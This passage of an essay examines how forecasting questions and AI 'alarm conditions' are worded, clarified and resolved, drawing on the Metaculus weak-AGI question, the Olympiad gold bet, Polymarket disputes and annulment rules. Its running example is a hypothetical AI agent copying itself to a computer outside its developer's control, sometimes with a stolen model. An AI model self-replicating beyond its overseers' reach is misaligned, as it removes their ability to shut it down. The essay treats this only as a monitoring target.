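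Adding requirements that must all be met can reduce false alarms, but it also makes the criteria more likely to miss a real event, and this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose, again as an invented case, that the criteria require four test results and an existing AI system could pass all four tests. For each test, there is a 0.7 chance that somebody runs it on the system and reports the result. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four results appear is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The criteria would therefore miss about three-quarters of such systems, even though each one could pass every test.

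Such a condition is also weak evidence that the event hasn't happened when it stays unmet. In the earlier example, the event has a 10% chance, so it happens in 100 of the 1,000 cases, and it goes unreported in 76 of them. If the four tests never give a false alarm, there are 976 cases with no alarm, and the event has happened in about 7.8% of those. An unmet condition therefore reduces the probability only from 10% to 7.8%. If P(Y | E) were 0.9, it would reduce the probability to about 1.1%.

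The chances won't be independent. A company that runs one test will probably run the others, and if it always ran all or none, the probability would be 0.7. But four tests from different fields may need different equipment and different people, and then 0.24 could be about right.

### The weakly general AI question

A Metaculus question with four tests has been open for more than six years. An early version was headlined *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means a machine that can handle the range of intellectual tasks that people can. The current headline, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), uses a weaker term.

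The early text requires a system that can do four things, which it describes as easy for a typical college-educated person:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
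- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of real-time play

One unified system must be capable of all four. It should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects it sees during the game. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs combined for the purpose.

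Each of the four tests looks like a fair sign of general ability, but each also involves something that has little to do with it. One is based on the Loebner Prize, a defunct chatbot competition, and Metaculus's administrators have had to decide what kind of test a machine would have had to pass to win it. They saw in old transcripts that judges had put Winograd questions to the chatbots, and concluded that the clause means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. A casual chat with people who know little about AI would not count. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, calls this the hardest of the four requirements because no other has an opponent trying to make the machine fail.

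Forecasters have raised two further difficulties that a more intelligent model would not remove. A judge could identify most commercial chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because the chatbot would refuse to answer. A developer can train a model not to refuse, but no one does that to a commercial product just to settle a forecasting question. Checking the limit on SAT exams also requires knowing what is in the training data, which AI companies are reluctant to disclose.

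Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported on 14 February that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, had posted that three of the question's four tests had been passed and only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with a result equivalent to the Loebner test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. Counting milestones across different models is a reasonable way to track the history of AI, but the question requires one model to pass all four tests. Blockchain.News also cautioned that independent confirmation of the claims varied.

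*The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, quotes him as joking that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now". The joke assumes that a lab could finish the list whenever it chose to, which nobody has publicly shown. If that is true, the date of "weakly general AI" now depends on whether someone at a large company chooses to spend a few weeks on a game from 1984.

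The question had not resolved by 26 October 2026, when Metaculus still listed it as open with about 1,800 forecasters.

### Why the date moved

The forecasters' median date for weak AGI has moved both earlier and later. It was 18 October 2025 when a Manifold user wrote *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. On Metaculus it was 21 October 2027 in February 2025, 19 April 2027 at the end of that August, and August 2028 in late July 2026. The October copy gives 3 September 2027. AI systems improved greatly over the same period. In a March 2026 post carried by Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick, citing the writer Stefan Schubert, pointed out that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT existed.

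Part of the delay up to July can be explained without assuming that forecasters found AI disappointing or had begun to notice the fine print. In August 2025 the forecast put a 25% chance on a date before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. Someone who held exactly those views, and learned nothing afterwards except that the question was still open on 9 January, would have to drop the 25% of the probability that lay before that day. Their new median would be the date that used to have 62.5% of the probability before it. That date lies between April 2027 and June 2030, and if the probability is spread evenly between the two, it is in November 2028.

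Waiting alone can therefore produce a delay as long as the one that occurred, so the delay is poor evidence for any other cause. This doesn't prove that waiting caused the delay, because the median isn't one person's forecast.

The other explanations are guesses with varying support. Forecasters may have read the criteria more closely. There is slight evidence of this on Manifold, where one trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. Forecasters may also have concluded that no company would bother to run the tests. The crowd also grew from 1,523 forecasters in February 2025 to about 1,800 in October 2026, and the newcomers may have had different opinions.

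Waiting can't explain the move back towards 2027, because it can only push a date later. Something must have made forecasters more optimistic between July and October. It may have been OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September, but that is also a guess.

The October forecast gave a 25% chance to a date before 23 September 2026, even though that date had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions. But the early text dates the resolution from the first public description of a system "subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria", so a forecaster could reasonably believe that the right system was already public and only the judgement was missing. Waiting is a weaker argument against a forecaster who believes this.

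A separate question gives a rough check on how much of the delay comes from the game. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected an AI to learn the game in less than 30 minutes by 28 February 2026. That limit is far stricter than 100 hours, yet their median date was nearly 14 months earlier than the median for the four tests together. Only 61 people had answered this question, against 1,674 for the joint question, so the two groups may just have disagreed. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the difficulty were getting one system to pass all four tests, with the game only part of that difficulty.

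Meanwhile, people have run AI systems on games they find more interesting. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how, in September, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, without human help. Many readers would find that more impressive than exploring 24 rooms on an Atari, but it doesn't meet the criteria because they specify a different game. Even with the right game, there would have been a dispute, because the software paused *Portal* while the model was thinking and supplied the player's position along with the screenshots. The Metaculus text allows visual inputs and standard controls, and measures practice in real-time play. CozyBlaze didn't present the run as a benchmark.

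The definition also affects other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between a "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, and in October the median answer was 28.1 months. If the four tests set the starting date and nobody plays the game for another two years, the interval will be two years shorter even though superintelligence arrives no sooner.

### The stricter question

A second Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", has stricter criteria. According to a copy from February 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields. It must also pass a coding test and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. The median forecast was April 2033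 in that copy and 8 November 2030 in October.

The newer question is better drafted in some respects. It describes the Turing test itself, while the older one depends on a prize that no longer exists. A single demonstration is enough, and the question accepts something "sufficiently similar" for both the Turing test and the car, so the model doesn't have to be that particular Ferrari kit. But Metaculus's administrators must then judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

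A still more detailed question on Metaculus reduces that judgement further. It requires at least two hours of conversation and judges who are experts in how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, at least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least one of them. The administrators still have to exclude cheating and conflicts of interest, but they no longer have to decide what "pass" means.

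The robot requirement brings the trivial pathway back. An AI that could do every office job in the world but couldn't assemble a model racing car would not count as general. Someone who cares about robots will think this correct, but someone who wrote the condition because they feared mass unemployment, or AI systems doing AI research, would be waiting for the wrong signal. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies the criteria so that traders can bet on the same thing. This is sensible for comparing platforms, but it keeps the robot requirement too.

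### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Contests held by other people seem to avoid much of this. The International Mathematical Olympiad takes place every year whether or not any AI company is interested, outsiders write the problems, and the standard for a gold medal is known. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, made a bet involving AI and the gold medal. A Manifold market tracked it with the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* by the end of 2025.

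Traders still argued about whether a model finished after the Olympiad could count. One recalled that Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability" existing at the end of 2025. The Olympiad is held in July, so a model finished in November could have the capability without having competed. Another trader thought it fair to test such a model on the most recent problems, as long as it hadn't seen them, and noted that a Metaculus question on the 2025 informatics Olympiad worked that way. On that view, an AI could "get gold" in December, five months after the Olympiad. The same trader left the decision to Yudkowsky and Christiano, who had made the bet.

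Both readings are defensible, but they measure different things. Testing a model afterwards keeps the contest's timing from affecting the result, which makes it a better measure of capability. But by November the solutions are widely available online, and someone has to verify that the model wasn't exposed to them. That risk is much lower in a live contest.

An AI ultimately reached the standard at the contest itself. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), which grades public predictions about AI, counts the prediction of a gold medal by 2025 as a hit because Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42. Anyone who accepted that score did not need the argument about later testing.

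The ledger's ruling is based on the score, and a slightly different condition could have led to a different ruling on the same day. Read literally, "An AI wins a gold medal" requires the organisers to enter a machine in a competition for school students. If they marked its answers without entering it, it could earn a gold-standard score but no medal. A condition might also require the Olympiad's own markers to grade the work, which would exclude a score that a company awarded itself. Gemini Deep Think would have failed a condition requiring a model that anyone can download, because Google keeps it on its own servers.

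Each of these requirements has a purpose. Official grading protects against a company marking its own AI's work too generously. Someone worried about the spread of AI that no company can recall has good reason to require a downloadable model. Formal entry is harder to defend, because it depends on the organisers' rules about contestants and is almost no evidence of mathematical ability. A drafter can test each requirement by imagining the event without it. If the drafter would be just as alarmed by an AI that solved five of the six problems but was refused a medal by the organisers, the criteria should not require a medal.

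The Olympiad prediction was the only hit among the five that the ledger had settled by September 2026. The ledger counted Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. That may well be right, but a defender of the prediction could name companies that put agents to work that year and argue that this is what "join" meant. The Olympiad result, a score of 35 out of 42, is much harder to dispute.

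### A test, or a council, or something equivalent

Writers of AI questions have proposed a way to keep the precision of a named test without depending on somebody to run it. Their example asks whether a neural model, meaning an AI built from a neural network, will score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. The exam is a set of tasks from a 2019 DeepMind paper. Taken alone it has the Angry Birds problem, because researchers may lose interest in those particular tasks. The criteria therefore offer three ways to reach Yes:

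- there is a credible report of a neural model scoring at least 70% on the DeepMind tasks
- or a council of experts judges it 95% likely that such a model could be built if a sufficiently competent lab tried
- or a neural model has done something on another benchmark that the council judges equally impressive, with 95% confidence

An open database of 76 AI questions lists the question's robustness as high. If the weakly general AI question had the same clause, it might have resolved some time ago, or the council might have reviewed the claims and found that no single system was close. The public would learn more from either outcome than it does while the required game goes unplayed.

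The early Metaculus text already had a weaker version. Instead of demonstrating that an existing system can satisfy the criteria, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it can. But a company gains little from volunteering that its product is AGI of even the weak kind. The early text also provides for a panel, made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses, to settle disputes by majority vote over whether a given system qualifies. The panel cannot declare that a system would have passed a test nobody ran.

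The council's power to do so also creates a problem. Even a clairvoyant could not see what would have happened if a competent lab had tried, only what the council would later say. Forecasting the condition therefore means forecasting the council's opinion, which depends on who its members are. Choosing and controlling resolvers is a separate problem. People who dislike the verdict can also dispute "sufficiently competent" or "equally impressive", which are at least as vague as "pursuing goals of its own".

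Suppose, in another invented example, that the event again has a 10% chance and a named test catches it only 70% of the time because people don't always run the test. The test's false-alarm rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 cases, there are 70 real alarms and 45 false ones, so 61% of alarms are real. A council that spots 80% of the events the test missed raises the number of real alarms to 94. But if it also wrongly declares an alarm in 10% of the cases with no event and no alarm from the test, it adds about 86 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real drops to 42%.

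The 95% rule is meant to prevent this. If the council declares an alarm only when it is at least 95% sure, and it is right as often as it expects to be, no more than one in 20 of its declarations would be wrong, and its 24 additional real alarms would bring only about one false alarm. The rule therefore depends on whether the experts' 95% can be trusted, which they will rarely find out because each declaration concerns a test that no one has run. A drafter could get some evidence by asking candidates for the council to predict the results of tests that are about to be run anyway, and comparing their confidence with how often they were right.

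The clause also doesn't fix one fault in the named test. If 50 models take the same test and the condition counts only the best score, that score partly reflects luck and partly how hard the developer worked on that test. Fifty models whose true score is 68% will probably produce at least one result above 70% if results vary by a few points. The clause's drafters admit that they have no good default way of handling this. Requiring the winner to repeat its score on new problems would help with both the luck and the tuning, but someone would have to write the problems and run the test again.

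For an alarm condition, the branch about tests that nobody has run seems worth its risks, because a result is often missing only because nobody bothered to run the test. The branch about other benchmarks is harder to justify, since "equally impressive" could be used to compare any two achievements. An author could narrow it by naming two or three acceptable substitutes in advance. The condition could also let the council rule only after the named test has gone unused for six months, and require it to publish the evidence behind each verdict. For the Atari game, that evidence might include runs on similar games, provided that nobody paused them to let the model think.

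## Clarifying a condition after it has been published

However many borderline cases an author lists, someone eventually thinks of one the text doesn't cover. A forecasting platform can then issue a clarification, which is an official statement of how to read a question's criteria, made after the question opens.

Suppose a published condition reads, "An AI agent copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control before 1 January 2028." An agent usually has two parts, an AI model and an ordinary program that sends the model instructions and carries out its replies. Some months after publication, a reader points out that an agent could copy only the program to an outside computer and keep using the model on the developer's servers over the internet. The author had not considered this case, and it is unclear whether it counts as the agent copying itself.

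### Three policies for the same gap

On Metaculus, a forecaster who spots such a gap tags the administrators in a comment, and their response depends heavily on how long the question has been open. Metaculus puts fairness to forecasters first, and a clarification that changes a question's meaning can hurt the scores of people who read it differently. Administrators are most willing to clarify a newly opened question, because forecasters lose almost nothing by revising their forecasts then. They may also step in later if the criteria contradict each other, or if they can add a missing detail without substantially changing the meaning.

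A clarification that adds a missing detail can also change the question. Suppose half the forecasters think a copy of the program alone would count as the event and give it a 60% chance, while the other half think it wouldn't count and give 10%. A ruling for either side would change the question that the other half had been answering. This does little harm in the first week, but after a year it is hard to justify, and Metaculus may have to close the question without scoring it.

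Metaculus also discourages people from saving an objection for later. If nobody mentioned a problem with the wording while the question was open, an objection raised after it closes has to meet a higher standard of evidence.

A forecaster who asked Good Judgment about the copied program would probably not get a ruling. GJ Open generally gives no guidance on hypothetical cases, so that it stays free to weigh all the details of a real one. It suggests asking other forecasters and estimating how likely each scenario is. It accepts formal requests for clarification, and may consult the question's sponsor before answering. It adds any official clarification to the question, with the date.

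Refusing to rule on hypotheticals is reasonable because imagined cases leave out details. If Good Judgment ruled that a copy of the program alone doesn't count, an agent might later copy its program and connect it to a stolen copy of the model that criminals were running. The ruling would seem to exclude this case, which is much closer to what the condition was about. But without a ruling, forecasters have to predict the company's judgement as well as the event. An alarm author who refused to discuss hypotheticals would have a worse problem, because readers would suspect the author of leaving room to deny that the condition had been met.

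Polymarket clarifies more freely, and often much later. Traders can ask for a clarification in its chat channels, and the company may respond by adding a note headed "Additional context" to the market's rules. Polymarket records these notes on a blockchain, a public ledger, and its policy is that a note cannot change the question's fundamental intent. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, a note can appear at any time before the market resolves, even during a dispute.

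The token holders who vote on disputes only have to consider a clarification, but in practice they follow it. UMA, the project whose token they hold, claimed in *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) that they had never voted against one. Polymarket Guide reports that they have, though not recently.

UMA defends the notes by arguing that traders with money at stake will exploit any loophole, and that no rule writer can foresee everything, such as a candidate dropping out of a race. But in some notes, Polymarket goes well beyond filling a gap and judges the outcome as well as explaining the rules. In a disputed market on whether TikTok would be banned in 2025, it pointed out that a law banning TikTok had taken effect and concluded that the market "should resolve to 'Yes'".

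Other notes are written to leave an ambiguity unresolved. In July 2025 a congressional committee subpoenaed Ghislaine Maxwell for an interview in prison, and traders disagreed about whether this would count as testifying before Congress. According to Polymarket Guide, Polymarket worded its clarification to preserve the ambiguity and keep the market open, and it sometimes limits the scope of a note to sustain trading. If so, the wording of a note can depend on the platform's wish to sustain trading, and not only on what the question means.

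Very occasionally, Polymarket states in a market's rules that it will make no updates or clarifications, as it did for "Was Biden senile?". This tells traders that they will have only the original text to go on, though it withholds help from the questions most likely to cause a dispute. It also gives traders no reason to request clarifications in order to push up the price of their own shares, as some do. Kalshi adds details when traders are confused about the rules but accepts no responsibility to do so, according to its *Additional Details*.

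### The Thailand–Cambodia market

On 24 July 2025, a few hours after Thailand had confirmed air strikes on Cambodia, Polymarket opened a market on whether Thailand would strike by the end of the next day. Only strikes after 1 p.m. Eastern Time on the 24th counted. The rules, as copied in Accrue's *Thailand strikes Cambodia by Friday?*, required a strike "officially acknowledged by the Thailand government or a consensus of credible reporting". They set no deadline for the acknowledgement. The market's trading volume was about $15 million.

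Reports of a new strike appeared early on 25 July. The Thai government denied hitting a temple on the border, a Cambodian general insisted that Thailand had attacked, and Reuters published confirmation from its reporters on the ground. Most traders evidently didn't think this was enough for the market to resolve "Yes". Polymarket Guide's *Did Thailand strike Cambodia?* puts the price of a "Yes" share at 5 cents as the deadline passed.

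The timeline in Polymarket Guide's *What Happened?* continues the next day:

- At midnight somebody proposed "No" as the outcome, and another user disputed it six minutes before it would have become final.
- Shortly before 5 a.m. somebody proposed "No" again, and a second dispute followed within the hour.
- At 11:14 a.m. a Thai government report surfaced that confirmed air strikes on 24 and 25 July. "Yes" shares rose from 12 cents to 99.

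The outcome now depended on whether a confirmation that appeared 11 hours after the deadline could count. An hour before token holders began to vote, Polymarket ruled that they could use information published after the deadline. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* notes that the ruling did not settle whether a qualifying strike had taken place. The first vote was inconclusive. In the second, 95.89% of the vote went to "Yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution*.

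The ruling was reasonable, because the date in the rules applied to the strike, but its timing was less so. Someone who read the deadline as also covering the confirmation, and sold "Yes" shares at 12 cents that morning, gave up 88 cents a share. Traders largely accepted that late information counted, but the ruling led some to argue that voters should judge a proposed outcome only on the evidence available when it was proposed.

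Many complaints were about the people behind the ruling. Users told Polymarket Guide and one another that they didn't know who wrote the clarifications or whether those people had read the evidence traders collected. Some thought Polymarket should have left the matter to the token holders. Others accused a well-known trader of asking for clarifications only when they would help him.

These complaints look stronger in light of the Strategy bitcoin market, where Polymarket later refused to count late confirmation. A careful reader might even have expected Polymarket to refuse it in the Thai market and accept it in the Strategy market. The Thai market's definition of a strike included acknowledgement, so there was some basis for requiring it by the deadline, whereas the Strategy rules required only that the company sell. The note, as Galaxy quotes it, doesn't mention the earlier ruling or explain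 the difference. Galaxy, which lost money on the result, wants platforms to lock the criteria when they list a market and to forbid any clarification that changes the standard of evidence after people have bet.

Traders could not easily have looked up the earlier ruling either. Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* reports that in August 2025 two publicly known people handled clarifications for a site that had created more than 50,000 markets in a year, and there was no public archive of their decisions. The token holders did have precedents, but most users never saw them. Polymarket Guide asks Polymarket for a rulebook, a database of precedents and published reasons. Polymarket has since begun to write longer clarifications that cite sources and give reasons, though the two sentences Galaxy quotes from the Strategy note do neither.

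### Whether intent can override the wording

People who write rules can settle the details early, or they can state a few principles and settle the details when a case comes up. American accounting standards lean towards detailed rules, and international ones towards principles such as consistency and honest disclosure. Suppose a company ends its financial year on 18 December to leave out a large loss on the 23rd. Detailed rules forbid this only if one of them fixes the end of the year, but it plainly violates a principle of honest disclosure, even if nobody had thought of the trick before.

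Forecasting platforms mostly settle the details early, for strong reasons. Specific rules make outcomes easier to predict. A driver can obey a speed limit but has to guess what a police officer will consider unsafe. A few friends may agree on what a question is for, but thousands of strangers won't, and some will have bet money on the answer. Anyone who appeals to the question's intent after the event already knows which interpretation would benefit them. If the platform follows only the text, it doesn't have to judge whether they are sincere.

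The case for following a question's intent is that people read forecasts to learn about the world, and a clearly worded question can still miss what they want to know. For example, a question about whether the Senate will pass a particular gun bill, identified by its number, is easy to resolve. But if Congress enacted the same measure in a different bill, the question would resolve No even though the change its readers cared about had happened. Asking about "a bill such as" the numbered one would cover this, but people could then argue about how similar the other bill has to be. Adding rules doesn't always help. A clause that keeps the last figure published under an old method makes clear which figure to use, but that figure may be badly out of date.

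A middle position is to use intent to choose between readings when the wording is ambiguous, but not to override clear wording. Metaculus comes close to this by following a reasonable interpretation of the written text, taking context into account. Its FAQ discusses a hypothetical question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. The words might be read to include the 1945 bombings, but Metaculus relies on common sense to understand that the question is about the next detonation.

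People also disagree about whether a text is clear. The traders who held "Yes" in the Strategy market thought that "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 31 May needed no interpretation. Whoever decides that a text is ambiguous has therefore largely decided the case.

An alarm author can reduce this problem by stating the intent in advance, in one sentence inside the criteria. For the copying condition, the sentence might be "The purpose is to detect agents that their developer can no longer switch off." This settles two cases the author didn't foresee. If an agent copies only its program, the developer can stop the copy by cutting off its access to the model, so the case doesn't count. The case does count if the copied program uses a stolen model, because the developer can't cut off access to it.

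The author should use this sentence only to choose between reasonable readings. Suppose an agent copies both its program and its model to an outside machine, and the developer shuts the copy down an hour later. The wording plainly covers this, so the condition has been met, even if the author now finds the event unimpressive. A prediction market pays out automatically once its condition is met, but an alarm's author can record that the condition was met, explain why it was a poor one and decline to act. The author will lose some credibility by doing this, but less than by claiming that the event never fitted the wording.

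### Rules for amending an alarm condition

Four rules would make it harder to reinterpret a condition after the fact, but each would also make it harder to correct an honest mistake, some much more than others.

The author could begin by publishing a draft and inviting objections for, say, 30 days, especially from the people most likely to dispute the condition later. Changing the text is least disruptive at this stage, which is also why Metaculus prefers to clarify young questions. One Polymarket user argued that an early review would probably have caught the faults in a market about the National Guard, since a similar market had run two months before. An objection period commits the author to very little, because they can still amend the text when it ends. Its weakness is that an AI company might notice an ambiguity and say nothing, in case it proves useful later.

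Amendments to a published condition should carry a date and apply only to later events. Polymarket has sometimes worked this way. After a dispute over a NASCAR market, it wrote clearer rules for the next event's markets, as Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket's Response* describes. It also added a clause on ambiguous evidence to its later markets on Thai strikes.

The Thai clause was also flawed because it kept a market open while the evidence was unclear but set no limit on how long. Polymarket Guide's *The Aftermath* explains that a real strike would eventually be confirmed, but if there had been no strike, reporters would probably lose interest and publish nothing that could resolve the market to "No". An alarm condition with such a clause needs a date after which an unconfirmed event counts as not having happened unless new evidence appears.

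"Later events" has to mean events that happen after the amendment, whenever people learn of them. Suppose an agent copies itself in March, the author narrows the definition in May without knowing this, and the news comes out in June. The text in force in March should apply. Otherwise, a developer that already knew about the incident could suggest the narrower definition in April and present it as a harmless improvement.

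This rule makes some honest mistakes binding. For example, an author who means to write 10²⁷ training operations but types 10¹⁷ has published a condition that many existing models already satisfy. A sensible exception would allow a backdated correction when another part of the text, such as the headline, shows that the wording is a slip. Metaculus is similarly willing to clarify criteria that contradict each other. The exception shouldn't cover an author who claims to have chosen the wrong measure, because someone trying to escape an alarm would say the same thing. In that case, the original condition should still be judged as written, and the revised one should apply only from the date it is published.

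A condition can drift even if every amendment is dated. An author could narrow the definition after each near miss and never have to be alarmed. To guard against this, the author can judge events by both the original and the amended text until the original's deadline. This takes extra work, but it lets readers see the effect of the amendments, for example if events have met the original condition three times and the latest version never.

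A public log of rulings would address the complaints about Polymarket most directly. Each entry needs the date, the question somebody asked, the ruling, the reason and the version of the text it applies to. A ruling and its reason might read, "A copy of the program alone does not count, because the developer can still cut off the model." The reason is the most useful part because later readers can infer from it, but not from the ruling alone, that the ruling doesn't extend to a stolen model.

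A log can also preserve mistakes, if a poor first ruling becomes the basis for later ones. Polymarket seems to have been undecided about precedents. It once suggested to UMA that they should be avoided, and two days later it hoped the community could agree on fair ones and make them available to the person writing the rules. The author can overrule a bad precedent for future events and record why. A long log also becomes fine print that hardly anyone reads. Polymarket users objected to digging through years of judgements to find out how a market might resolve. The author should therefore copy the important rulings into the condition each time they amend it.

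The last rule concerns people who first discover that the wording is ambiguous after the event. Barring such claims outright would stop a company from announcing in 2027 that "copies itself" had always been vague. But this is the rule most likely to lock in an honest mistake, because some gaps only become visible when an event exposes them. A bar also would not settle whether the condition was met. If the text really has two readings, somebody still has to choose between them.

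Metaculus's higher standard of evidence for late claims of ambiguity is a better model than a ban on them. In the condition, the author could require anyone making a late claim to quote the disputed words, set out both readings and show that readers with no stake in the matter, given only the text, arrive at both. An objection logged before the event would only have to meet the ordinary standard. "Late" should mean after the event itself for the developer, who may know about an incident months before anyone else, but it can mean after the first public report for everyone else.

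If a late claim meets the standard, the reading that better fits the sentence about the condition's purpose applies. Sometimes both readings fit that sentence equally well, and then the accurate log entry is that the text does not determine which one applies.

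## Annulled, ambiguous and void: when a question gets no verdict

A forecasting platform can close a question without an answer if neither the question's wording nor a later clarification settles it. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous if the facts are too unclear, because reports conflict or nobody has published the information. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

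The condition about an AI agent copying itself to an outside computer could go without a verdict for two reasons. If the logs are missing and nobody can tell whether the agent copied anything, the outcome is ambiguous, and the remedy is better evidence. If everyone agrees that the agent copied its program but not its model, and the text can be read either way on whether that counts, Metaculus would probably annul the question. The condition then needs better wording. Metaculus has had annulment as an option only since April 2023. Before that, it labeled all such questions "Ambiguous", so readers can't tell from an older question's label which problem it had.

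### Metaculus's grounds

Metaculus reserves Ambiguous for cases where there is no clear consensus about what happened. On its question *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?*, 760 forecasters put the chance at 25%, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. Russian forces reached the edge of the city early in the invasion, and the difficulty was probably establishing who had entered it and in what numbers. On a companion question about whether the Kyiv question would resolve as Ambiguous, 28 forecasters put the chance at 50%, so even people following the dispute could not predict whether there would be a verdict.

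Annulment applies when a question's criteria don't cover what happened. A probable example is Metaculus' *Will a technical problem be identified as the cause of the crash* (2022), about a China Eastern airliner. The headline doesn't cover a long investigation that has yet to name a cause. Readers could disagree about whether to resolve that as No or keep waiting for an answer. Forecasting closed in June 2022, and in November the question resolved as Ambiguous, the only no-verdict label then available. An alarm condition that applies "unless investigators attribute the incident to a malfunction" has the same gap.

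Other questions fail because they rely on an unchecked assumption. *When will Russia's nuclear readiness scale return to Level 1?* (AlyssaStevens, 2022) seems to be one of these, because "return" assumes that Russia had left Level 1. The question was due to stay open until January 2024 but resolved as Ambiguous in September 2022. The Facebook question mentioned earlier assumed that the company had not yet added the feature.

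An AI question failed even faster. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft announced that he and Greg Brockman would lead a new research team there. RyanBeck (2023), in *When will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's "advanced AI research team" release*, asked when that team would release a model or a new feature. The question opened on 21 November and was due to close in June 2026. Altman was back at OpenAI within days, and Metaculus annulled the question on the 29th, presumably because there was no longer a team to ask about. Leaving it open would have led, two and a half years later, to the true but useless finding that the team had released nothing.

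Metaculus advises writers to state what happens if an assumption fails, but admits that assumptions are hard to spot in advance. In *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery using one of* (2025), about 1,300 forecasters gave a 75% chance that people could order coffee through a major AI interface before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question 20 days after it opened. A week before the annulment, OpenAI had released Operator, an agent that could use shopping websites. This may have exposed a gap in the question's wording, though that is a guess. Metaculus also annulled a question about when an AI would be better than humans at Metaculus forecasting. Its headline doesn't specify which humans the AI has to beat.

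A question can also be practically impossible to resolve as No. Metaculus opened *Will any remaining FTX depositor withdraw any amount of tradeable assets from* (2022) in November 2022, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was collapsing. One documented withdrawal would have been enough for a Yes, but a No would have required showing that none of FTX's customers had withdrawn anything. The question resolved as Ambiguous, probably for this reason.

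Metaculus objects to questions that resolve Yes if the event happens and are annulled otherwise, because they give forecasters bad incentives. Forecasters are scored only if the event happens, so their best forecast is 100%, however unlikely the event is.

### Void, 50-50 and N/A

Good Judgment uses a single term, void, and applies it on broader grounds. GJ Open may void a question when there is "substantial controversy or uncertainty" about the outcome or about a source's credibility. It also voids conditional questions when the condition fails. For example, forecasters might predict whether a developer will sue if a state bans its model. If no state does, there is nothing to score. Voiding that question is harmless, but controversy would be a dangerous ground for cancelling an AI alarm because any organization with a press office can create it.

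If neither outcome of a market applies, which Polymarket describes as rare, each token pays 50 cents regardless of what the trader paid for it. A trader who bought "Yes" at 10 cents makes 40 cents, and one who bought "No" at 90 cents loses 40, so this rule benefits whoever bought the outcome that seemed less likely. Polymarket has a separate outcome, "Too Early", for events that have not concluded. An alarm condition could include a similar outcome, so that nobody reports an unfinished investigation as a "No".

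On Manifold, an N/A outcome reverses every trade, even for people who had already sold at a profit. The essay *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that N/A should be a last resort because people can use it to cheat. In its example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. The creator collects if aliens come, and otherwise questions whether "aliens" meant extraterrestrials and suggests that a refund would be fairest. In the comments, a trader describes a variant in which a bettor notices an ambiguity, keeps quiet, takes the side with the higher payout and demands N/A if the ruling goes the other way.

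The essay's author concludes that a trader demanding N/A is a strong signal that the market should not resolve that way. This is partly right, because someone who expects to win doesn't want a refund, so the people asking for one will mostly be those who expect to lose. But a trader can be losing because of a bad ruling on genuinely unclear text, and the demand alone doesn't distinguish this from an attempt to escape a loss. A better test, also from the essay, is whether the ambiguity was equally likely to arise however events turned out. The ambiguity in the aliens market fails this test because it arises only if no aliens come.

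Failing that test distorts the record in a predictable direction. Suppose 1,000 alarm conditions each describe an event with a 10% chance of happening, and disputes cancel half of the cases where it happens but none of the others. Of the 950 conditions that get a verdict, 50 get a Yes, so such events appear to happen about 5% of the time instead of 10%.

Manifold creators can also resolve a market to a probability, such as 75% Yes, when something partly happened. This could work for an alarm whose response can be scaled. For example, a donor who promised $1 million for safety research might pay $750,000. It would not help with a promise to shut down a model, because that response is all or nothing.

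### How often questions get no verdict

Few figures are available on how often questions get no verdict. In one Metaculus tournament, professional forecasters predicted 96 questions and Metaculus annulled another four. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, and tested whether such agents could write and resolve forecasting questions.

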